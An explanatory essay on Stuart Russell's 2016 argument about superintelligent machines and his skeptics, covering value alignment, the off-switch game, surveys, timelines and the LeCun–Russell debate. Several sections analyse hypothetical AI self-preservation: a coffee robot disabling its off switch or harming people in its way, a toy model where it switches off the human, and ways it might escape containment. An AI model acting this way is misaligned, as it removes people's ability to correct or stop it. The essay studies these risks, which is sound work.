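# Stuart Russell's "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" and the AI-Risk Skeptics of 2015 and 2016

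## What the essay argues and whom it answers

In June 2016, Scientific American published *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a short essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine, meaning one much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would be dangerous if it pursued something other than what people want. He thinks engineers could reduce the danger by building machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI) with Peter Norvig, was writing partly against his own colleagues. Near the end of the essay, he complains that some AI researchers have dismissed the problem out of hand.

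### Background

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that the danger should be taken seriously. Famous people soon issued their own warnings, three of which Sherman (2015) cited in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. The physicist Stephen Hawking thought that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared research on it to "summoning the demon", and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates did not understand why some people were unconcerned. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and became its first signatory, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*. The letter's main request was a modest one for more research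 to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for funding.

People could sign the letter without believing in the danger, and its text does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction." Its signatories include Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Russell names both among the people he is answering in his 2019 magazine article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research also signed, though Sherman quotes him as fundamentally doubting that people would lose control of AI. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said more bluntly that "there is no existential threat."

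Russell met some of the doubters in person in June 2015, at a debate hosted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Nearly everyone in the debate favored safety research. In ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, agrees that work on safety should begin at once. But he objects to talk of "doomsday scenarios", which he feared could dry up research money or provoke a backlash. When Russell took up the dispute in Scientific American a year later, it was therefore mostly about how large and how near the danger was, and whether dwelling on it did harm.

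### From the gorillas to the firewall

Russell opens by suggesting that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered animals would probably wish they had not. The comparison conveys unease but gives no reason for it, so he asks what specifically could go wrong. His answer is that a machine could turn out to be "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want". He dismisses as "just silly" the film scenario in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil.

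That answer depends on the idea of an objective, or utility function, which expresses what engineers build a machine to achieve as a score for each outcome. In a 2015 contribution to Edge, a website for essays by scientists, Russell had complained that AI researchers worked hard on maximizing the score but treated choosing it as someone else's job. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It might invent incredible technologies, but it would use them to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips. The neglected half of the work, making a machine's objective match what the people it affects want, is called value alignment.

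Russell supports his argument by quoting Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that anyone using a machine that people cannot efficiently interfere with needs to be certain that the purpose built into it "is the purpose which we really desire". Russell's quotation replaces Wiener's reason with an ellipsis. Wiener thought people would be unable to interfere because the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it has finished. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity is able to stop production, but he goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

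Russell argues that a robot can have a reason to interfere with its off switch even if nobody programs it to want to live. Suppose a robot's sole directive is to fetch coffee. If it can work out that it won't fetch any while switched off, it has "a strong incentive to ensure success by disabling its own off switch", and perhaps by exterminating anyone who might get in its way. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something pursued only because it helps achieve another goal. Russell took the point from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whom he credits in a longer essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The argument requires a robot that understands what its switch does, and it is strongest when fetching coffee is the robot's only objective. LeCun denied that machines would protect themselves unless their builders gave them the drive to. Russell disagrees, and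 expects that carelessness would lead to a kind of global chess match against superintelligent opponents, with the real world as the board.

Some researchers hoped to avoid the match by sealing the machine behind a firewall, where it would answer difficult questions but never act on the world. (Bostrom discusses such designs as "oracle AI".) Russell points out that this would mean giving up on superintelligent robots. He also doubts that it would work, since nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans. That is a reason to distrust the plan, but it doesn't prove that the plan would fail. Everyday firewalls protect systems that have to stay connected to the outside, and Russell does not consider whether a machine with a much more limited connection would be easier to contain.

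### The three principles

If containment is unreliable, the remaining course is to build machines whose goals do not conflict with human ones. Russell admits that this is far from easy, and recalls the stories in which a third wish goes on undoing the first two. He proposes three principles of design:

1. "The machine's purpose must be to maximize the realization of human values." It has no goal apart from this one, and no built-in drive toward self-preservation.
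2. "The machine must be initially uncertain about what those human values are." It may learn more as it goes along, but may never reach complete certainty.
3. The machine must have a way of finding those values out, namely "by observing the choices that we humans make".

He uses the first two to reverse the coffee robot's incentive. A robot built on them is sure that it should serve human values but unsure what they are. It expects a human to press the off switch only to prevent something that runs against those values. Shutting down in that case serves the robot's own purpose, so it gains by keeping the switch working. The reasoning relies on the human pressing the switch for good reasons. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues were then working out a mathematical version, the off-switch game, in which a robot chooses between acting, shutting itself down and letting a human decide. They call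 the last choice deference, meaning that the robot proposes an action and the human allows or stops it.

Russell's account of learning by observation draws on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of AI that infers what someone, whether "human, canine or cockroach", values from the choices they make. A robot that watches a person's morning routine, for example, learns how much coffee matters to humans. Practical algorithms already existed in 2016, but Russell says the field is in its infancy and would have to cope with people being irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in their powers of calculation. What they do is therefore an imperfect guide to what they value. His 2017 essay gives the example of two people playing chess, one of whom usually loses, but not on purpose. An observer who took every move as a sign of what the player wanted would conclude that the loser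 had been trying to lose.

People also want different things, so a robot would have to weigh one person's values against another's. Russell writes that some people are "just plain evil" and deserve neither help nor imitation. A better psychological model might recover what the clumsy chess player was trying to do, but no amount of observation will settle whose wishes should prevail when two people want incompatible things, or which wishes a machine should ignore. By 2017 Russell was calling conflicts of preference "a problem for social scientists as well as engineers". He tentatively suggested dealing with evil through a version of Kant's categorical imperative, reasoning that if everyone gave no weight to the well-being of others, nobody would get much of what they wanted.

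Russell was nonetheless optimistic in 2016 that machines could learn enough to pose no threat to humanity. They would have a vast written and filmed record of people doing things and of others reacting, and he thought algorithms that understand this record would be much easier to design than superintelligent machines. He also saw an economic incentive for safety. If one badly designed domestic robot cooks the family cat for dinner, not realizing that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value, "the domestic robot industry will be out of business". This argument is persuasive for failures that customers can see and punish. It is weaker for harm that nobody traces to the machine, and it does not apply to a first failure so large that no market survives to react. It also gives the skeptics some support, because companies with that much to lose would presumably work on the problem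 without warnings from professors.

### The three dismissals

Only in the last paragraph does Russell turn to his opponents. He names none of them and gives each view a sentence or so.

Some hold that people and machines will get along "as long as they work in teams". Russell replies that teamwork is not feasible unless the machines share human goals, which is what is in doubt. His reply is sound for superintelligent machines, but many who talked this way were thinking of less capable ones. The optimists in Sherman's article, for example, expected robots to work side by side with people, but they were describing the foreseeable future and machines that lacked creativity and common sense.

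Others say that we can just "switch them off", but Russell replies that this treats superintelligent machines as "too stupid to think of that possibility". Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio talk, though he did not place much faith in it. In his 2019 article, Russell called the switch-off argument perhaps the most common response he met among AI researchers.

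Russell writes that "still others think that superintelligent AI will never happen", but it is not obvious whom he meant. He later attacked a statement of this view in a report by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project, whose panel thought superhuman robots were probably not "even possible". That report appeared a few months after his essay, and in 2019 he said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that serious AI researchers had publicly expressed such a view. He may have been thinking of remarks at conference panels, which he says were the source of some of the objections.

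He answers the "never" camp with a story from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, by Russell's account, Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split other atoms.

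The dates are less certain than they look. The historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two versions, and she prefers the one in which he fretted over the problem for weeks and found the answer in early October. Even then he had only an idea, because he knew of no element that would behave as required. Physicists did not discover uranium fission until the end of 1938. The first working chain reaction came on December 2, 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with protons, and he was right that this method would never be a practical source of power.

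None of that undermines Russell's main point. An eminent expert was confident that something would not happen, and it happened within a decade. The example shows that such confidence can be mistaken, and that the missing idea may come from somewhere the expert is not looking. It cannot show that experts who deny superintelligence will also be wrong. Russell chose a famous mistake, but physicists have been just as confident, and correct, in denying that anyone will build a perpetual motion machine. To judge how reliable such denials are, one would also need to count those that held up.

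### The slides and the 2017 essay

The Scientific American essay contains neither the phrase "provably beneficial" nor an extended reply to colleagues who thought it too soon to worry, both of which readers may expect from Russell's later work. Russell writes only that there are "probably decades" in which to plan, and that solving the problem well enough to move forward seems feasible but not easy.

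Russell dealt with both matters in a talk at about the same time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on the risks of advanced AI, lists him in its *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* (2016) as a speaker on the opening day, May 27, 2016. His slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, contain nine "reasons not to pay attention", including that it is too soon to worry, each with a retort of a line or two. In them he proposes "provably beneficial AI", with an asterisk on each of the first two words.

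The 2017 essay repeats several passages of the magazine piece almost word for word and expands the list of objections to fourteen. Russell replies to those who would let an AI system choose its own goals that "we need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel". He answers the claim that nobody can control research by citing the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, after which molecular biologists held back from genetically engineering humans. His whole reply to Atkinson's worry about funding is "See nuclear power, tobacco, global warming." He also mentions that ITIF gave its 2015 Luddite of the Year award to Musk, Gates, Hawking and others, apparently including Russell himself. His tone is impatient, and he attributes the objections to defensiveness and perhaps a lack of imagination.

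The essay also includes the mathematics that the magazine had no room for. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the immediate reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The utility U(s) of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from then on if it acts as well as possible. In backgammon, the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is between −192 and +192. The utility of a position halfway through the game depends on all the dice rolls still to come. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the R that would explain observed behavior.

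Plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two flaws as a method of alignment. A robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself. And a person who silently makes coffee in the most efficient way teaches the robot less than one who explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are. To fix these flaws, Russell proposes the assistance game, or cooperative IRL (CIRL). Human and robot both work to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask questions.

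Uncertainty about the reward function affects a robot's behavior in such a game only if the robot can learn more about that function. Suppose a robot gives probability p to reward function R₁ and 1 − p to R₂, and will never observe any evidence about which is correct. The expected total reward of any plan is then the same as under the single function pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂, so the robot behaves exactly as if it were certain of that average. If a human's actions carry information about which function is correct, the equivalence fails, and asking first can be worth more than the best plan made without that information. The second principle therefore affects the robot's behavior only together with the third.

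The essay uses "provably beneficial" in a narrow sense. A machine qualifies if one can show that people should expect to do better with it than without it, whatever their actual reward function. Russell claims to have shown this only in some simple cases, and under assumptions he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

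## Is superintelligence too distant to worry about?

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat...*, Ng wrote that worrying about evil superintelligence today is "like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", where nobody has landed. Nearly all the economic value of AI's latest methods came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled, and the supply of labeled examples limits what the program can do. Ng hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning but thought nobody could predict when it would come. He also thought fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when AI was about to put people out of work.

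The joke is about distance, but it also suggests a stronger argument, that working on the problem early may not be useful. A planner trying to prevent overcrowding on Mars has no idea what the settlements will look like, so any plan made now would probably be wrong. Likewise, a researcher in 2016 could not know how a superintelligent machine would work, and might have had little concrete to work on. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reported that Ng admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. Ng had no objection to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

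Worrying early could itself do harm if, as Robert Atkinson feared, it reduces research funding. He raised the point at the June 2015 debate, where, by ITIF's account, panelists guessed that superhuman machines were anywhere from 5 to 150 years away. The same fear lay behind ITIF's 2015 Luddite Award. The public voted on ten nominees, including campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that limit automatic license plate readers, and the AI "alarmists" won with 27 percent (ITIF 2016). Atkinson did not consider Musk or Hawking Luddites personally, and he granted that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. But he complained that phrases like "summoning the demon" frighten policymakers and erode support. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, though nobody can say how much calmer language would have brought in.

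The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), the Stanford project whose doubts about superhuman robots Russell later attacked, published a more official version of the case in September 2016. Etzioni sat on its seventeen-member panel. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that nobody was likely to do so soon. They also feared that a suspicious public would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would impede the work of making it safe. This is a better argument than Atkinson's because here alarm would harm safety itself.

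The panel's brief limits what its answer can show. The project's standing committee had asked about a typical North American city up to 2030, so "imminent" covers about fifteen years. Loss of control was not among the eight areas the panel studied, although Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, lists it among the topics in the project's framing memo. An earlier panel that Horvitz convened in 2008 and 2009 disagreed about superintelligence but saw a need to study how to control what AI systems do. The Stanford panel was willing to look further ahead on economics, and thought it "not too soon" to debate how people should share the wealth AI produces, which is close to Russell's attitude to safety.

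The panel also wrote in AI100's *Overview* that no general-purpose AI existed and that each application took years of focused research. That was a fair description in 2016, but it no longer holds because the same models now both write software and prove theorems.

### What the surveys asked

Etzioni tried to settle the question with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honored for long and significant contributions. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

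In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5 percent of respondents. That total includes people with very different views. One fellow commented that it would probably take centuries, and Stuart Russell had also answered "more than 25 years". The article was milder than its title. Etzioni admitted that surveys have limited scientific value, and he counted the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI.

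Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can expect superintelligence in forty years and still think that work on its risks should begin now. Bostrom himself suspected that the expert dates in his book were too early. Dafoe and Russell added that anyone who ignores catastrophes more than 25 years away would have to ignore climate change as well. They were right that the survey could not support the article's title. But they too overreached when they suggested that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI "is inevitable". The fellows had said when they expected it, not that nothing could prevent it.

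Dafoe and Russell took their evidence about danger from a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents then had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and answer another question: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" They divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

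| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
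| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted, and these people were markedly more pessimistic than the rest. The overall figure of about one in three for a bad outcome therefore probably overstates how worried the field was. Dafoe and Russell mention only the most-cited authors and do not say that just 29 of them replied. More than half of these respondents, the share they report as seeing at least a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome, could be as few as 15 people. Even so, the most-cited authors on average gave an 8 percent probability to existential catastrophe alone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts see no threat.

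The two surveys give compatible dates. The most-cited authors gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and even odds that machines far better than any human in most professions would follow within 30 years. Most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed placed superintelligence more than 25 years away.

Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He gladly agreed that claims about AI risk need data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, and wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences. He did not address the objection that his own data were only about dates.

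### Russell's rule and the asteroid

Russell's 2017 essay argues that when to start work on any problem depends on "how much time is needed to devise and implement a solution", not on the date of the problem. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2066, nobody would call it too soon to worry. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already made a similar case. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination.

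Taken literally, the rule is wrong, because the date matters too. If a problem arrives in year T and a solution takes S years, work has to begin by T − S. In 2017 the asteroid was 49 years away. Engineers who needed 20 years to deflect it could have waited until 2046, but if they needed 60, they were already eleven years late. Russell is right, though, that a distant date alone does not justify waiting. Nobody knows either number for AI, which favors starting early, because early research is cheap and starting too late could be disastrous.

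The asteroid is also an easy case because astronomers could measure its orbit and engineers could practice on other asteroids. The formula assumes that S is the same whenever work begins, but Ng's argument gives reason to doubt this. If researchers will learn the important facts about superintelligent machines only when they are close to building them, ten years of work begun in 2016 might achieve less than one year of work in 2040. Russell nearly concedes this elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that AI needs further breakthroughs "that we will not know how to describe" until the best attempts at general-purpose systems fail in interesting ways.

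Russell's answer to Ng's Mars comparison doesn't show that early work on safety would be useful. He says a better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat. This answers the objection that the danger is remote, since researchers are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. But Ng could reply that, while everyone knows settlers need air, nobody in 2016 knew what a safe superintelligence needs. To answer him, Russell would have to point to early work that later applied to the machines people actually built.

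### Etzioni's warning signs

Anyone who advises waiting needs a way to tell when to stop. Etzioni proposed one in a 2020 article, which a critic on the forum LessWrong reproduced in full, with objections, in *Response to Oren Etzioni's How to know if artificial intelligence*. Etzioni named four developments as canaries in the coal mine that would warn that human-level AI was on its way. Until the canaries started dying, he wrote, Ng was "entirely correct". By late 2026, one of the four developments has occurred, and it is harder to tell whether the other three have.

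The warning sign that has already appeared is conversation, which Etzioni proposed as a limited version of Turing's test. When he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, Alexa could not suggest what to do. The sign would be a "substantive dialogue on a rich topic," which chatbots now manage routinely. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

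Etzioni's standard for self-driving cars was human-level driving, and he did not think a lower accident rate would be enough to meet it. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Etzioni was more concerned about unusual situations, in which the cars still make mistakes that few people would. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Ng had foreseen trouble of this kind and suggested, in Higginbotham's article, that construction workers carry beacons that self-driving cars could read.

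Etzioni said an AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult other doctors. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI tested its system MAI-DxO against generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 percent of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The system can evidently do much of the reasoning, but this test did not involve real patients, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job.

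The remaining sign is a machine that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni's example was a person who wants to drive, decides to work on parallel parking, sees that the angle was wrong and tries again. AI systems now do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, and this presumably involves some of these steps, but people often still choose the problem. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by a single model. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

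Etzioni's own test therefore implies that the time for waiting is over. He expected that after the first warning sign there would be "ample time" to design robust off switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni's How to know if artificial intelligence* objects that the signs are supposed to show that human-level AI is near, so anyone who waits for them may not have enough time left to prepare. It compares this to a government funding disease control only after a local epidemic has broken out.

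Etzioni had also compared planning for very unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of eternal hell is enough reason to live as a believer. The critic answers that people wear seat belts against much smaller risks. Etzioni's own survey supports the critic. Six of his 80 fellows, about one expert in thirteen, expected superintelligence within 25 years, which is too many to call the possibility remote.

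### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still put the broadest milestones decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports panelists' estimates of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests.

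These dates are later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but the milestone is much harder to reach, since their machine only had to match a typical human in most professions. The new milestone still falls short of superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Even so, 2050 is 24 years away, just within the 25 years that Etzioni considered foreseeable. If a solution takes several decades, as the writers for the World Economic Forum thought, anyone who begins in 2026 is starting late.

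The panel may also be too cautious. In an earlier round, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. An early success does not refute a 60 percent forecast, and mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the proofs. Another forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), slightly brought forward its estimates of when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding.

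Some of those who doubt the most dramatic forecasts no longer rely on the claim that superintelligence is distant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they expect the speed at which it transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They reject the view, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these human and organizational bottlenecks. They regard alignment as only one of many defenses, and society's resilience as the most neglected.

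This is a reason for calm even if machines become powerful, but it doesn't justify putting off preparation, because the S in Russell's rule is large if institutions change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform, and they announced a new research organization to study the bottlenecks.

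## Would a machine without malice resist being switched off?

Superintelligence would be much less dangerous if people could always switch it off, whether it is near or far. Russell held that a machine with almost any task has a reason to keep people from switching it off. Several of his best-known colleagues thought he was attributing animal instincts to machines.

### The case against a survival instinct

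Yann LeCun made the objection in a 2015 Business Insider interview, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He expected some machines to have emotions, which he regarded as the effect of basic drives and anticipated rewards. But he saw no reason for them to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy unless people built these in, and he couldn't see why anyone would. He thought engineers could build in altruism instead.

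LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador later gave a biological reason in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, and intelligence evolved to serve it. AI systems did not evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Even among animals, they argue, the urge to dominate is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are very clever but live largely alone. The article does not address the possibility that a program trained on human writing might pick up human attitudes to death without natural selection. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is skeptical of that too, arguing that stories about AI with a will to survive reflect people more than language models.

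In December 2014 Oren Etzioni objected that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", as the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) records. He thought a computer was no more likely to start pursuing its own purposes than a calculator was to start making its own calculations. In a 2017 lecture he applied this to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a top Go player, calling it a savant that did not even know it had won.

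Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different, but people can combine them. In a LessWrong discussion opened by SeekingEternity (2014), one commenter observed that a tool is one programming loop away from being an agent. A program that only suggests the next step becomes an agent once somebody adds a few lines of code to carry out that step and generate another. Companies have since done this on a large scale because agents are useful. Another commenter pointed out that a machine doesn't need goals of its own to do harm, since the goals people give it may be enough.

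LeCun's best argument, which does not depend on psychology, is that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". It would be like building a car with no brakes and a 1000 HP engine that nobody can turn off. He made the argument in a February 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. If a disaster needs five independent mistakes, each with a probability of one in ten, its probability is one in 100,000. The probability is much higher if the mistakes have a common cause, such as a company's haste.

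The researchers who expected people and machines to work in teams had a related safeguard in mind. If a machine must get a person's approval for any important action, it would need that approval to disable its off switch. This protects people as long as they understand what they are approving and the machine reports truthfully what it has done.

### What Russell's claim requires

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, replied to LeCun that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines. Russell certainly was not, and in his Scientific American essay staying switched on is only an instrumental goal. To say that nobody will build in a survival instinct is therefore no answer to him. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

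1. The machine chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and comparing how well each outcome serves its objective.
2. It predicts that it will achieve less if somebody switches it off before it has finished.
3. It can do something that makes this less likely.
4. Its objective gives too little weight to whatever people would lose if it did so.
5. It therefore interferes with the switch.

The conclusion follows from the conditions, but many machines do not meet them. A calculator does not plan. A chess program plans but represents only the board, so it cannot take its own shutdown into account. A more capable program might understand its off switch but be unable to reach it. LeCun argued in 2019 that essentially no existing system was autonomous in the relevant sense, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without using any objective.

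Russell expects objectives to leave things out, partly for a mathematical reason. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. For example, if designers score a robot only on how fast the coffee arrives, nothing in the score rewards slowing down for people in the corridor.

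The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answered in his 2019 article that the machine may understand the trouble completely, but that this will not change what it does if its objective does not count it as trouble.

### The Facebook exchange of 2019

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and the two sides argued at length in the comments. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces most of what they wrote. A commenter complained that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental goals. Russell then described a toy Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent whose actions have partly random results. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching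 the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent would necessarily press the button.

Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. A robot that doesn't try to stop the human can expect 1 − p. If pressing the button to prevent shutdown carries an expected loss of c, perhaps because the attempt may fail, a robot that presses it can expect 1 − c. It does better by pressing whenever c is less than p. Russell's model includes no such loss, so any chance of shutdown makes pressing the better choice.

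Zador objected that in reality the cost would be high, because people would retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. If c is 0.05 and p is 0.01, the robot does better by leaving the human alone. But the cost would probably fall as machines became more capable. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

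LeCun did not dispute the logic, but he thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He also pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true in the model, since the robot then has nothing left to gain. But the robot still has that reason until it delivers the coffee, and some objectives have no natural end, such as the commenter's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market.

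LeCun's main reply was that designers would build safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add more. This works in the toy model. If the designers subtract a penalty d for pressing the button, the robot does better by leaving the button alone whenever c + d is greater than p. Since p cannot exceed 1, any penalty above 1 is enough. But the penalty covers only the button. If the robot can also lock the door, or mislead the human about where the switch is, the designers need to have thought of that as well. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it, so he wanted machines that remain uncertain about it.

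LeCun compared this to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. Russell gave the example of social media systems built to maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, answered that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He considered this an ordinary correction. Russell thought it proved his point, because capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. The episode supports both of them, but it is a weak test of LeCun's view because the click-maximizing software had no plan for preventing its own replacement.

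LeCun also had a fallback argument, which he had first suggested in 2016 while saying he was "not being really serious". He argued that a second machine built only to neutralize a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. Chess is an example in his favor, but defending the world's computers may not be such a specialized task, and the defender might not have equal resources or start in time. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, pointed out that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased. He also suggested that Russell was worried that defensive robots would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives themselves. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than an army, with authority only over AI systems, not people.

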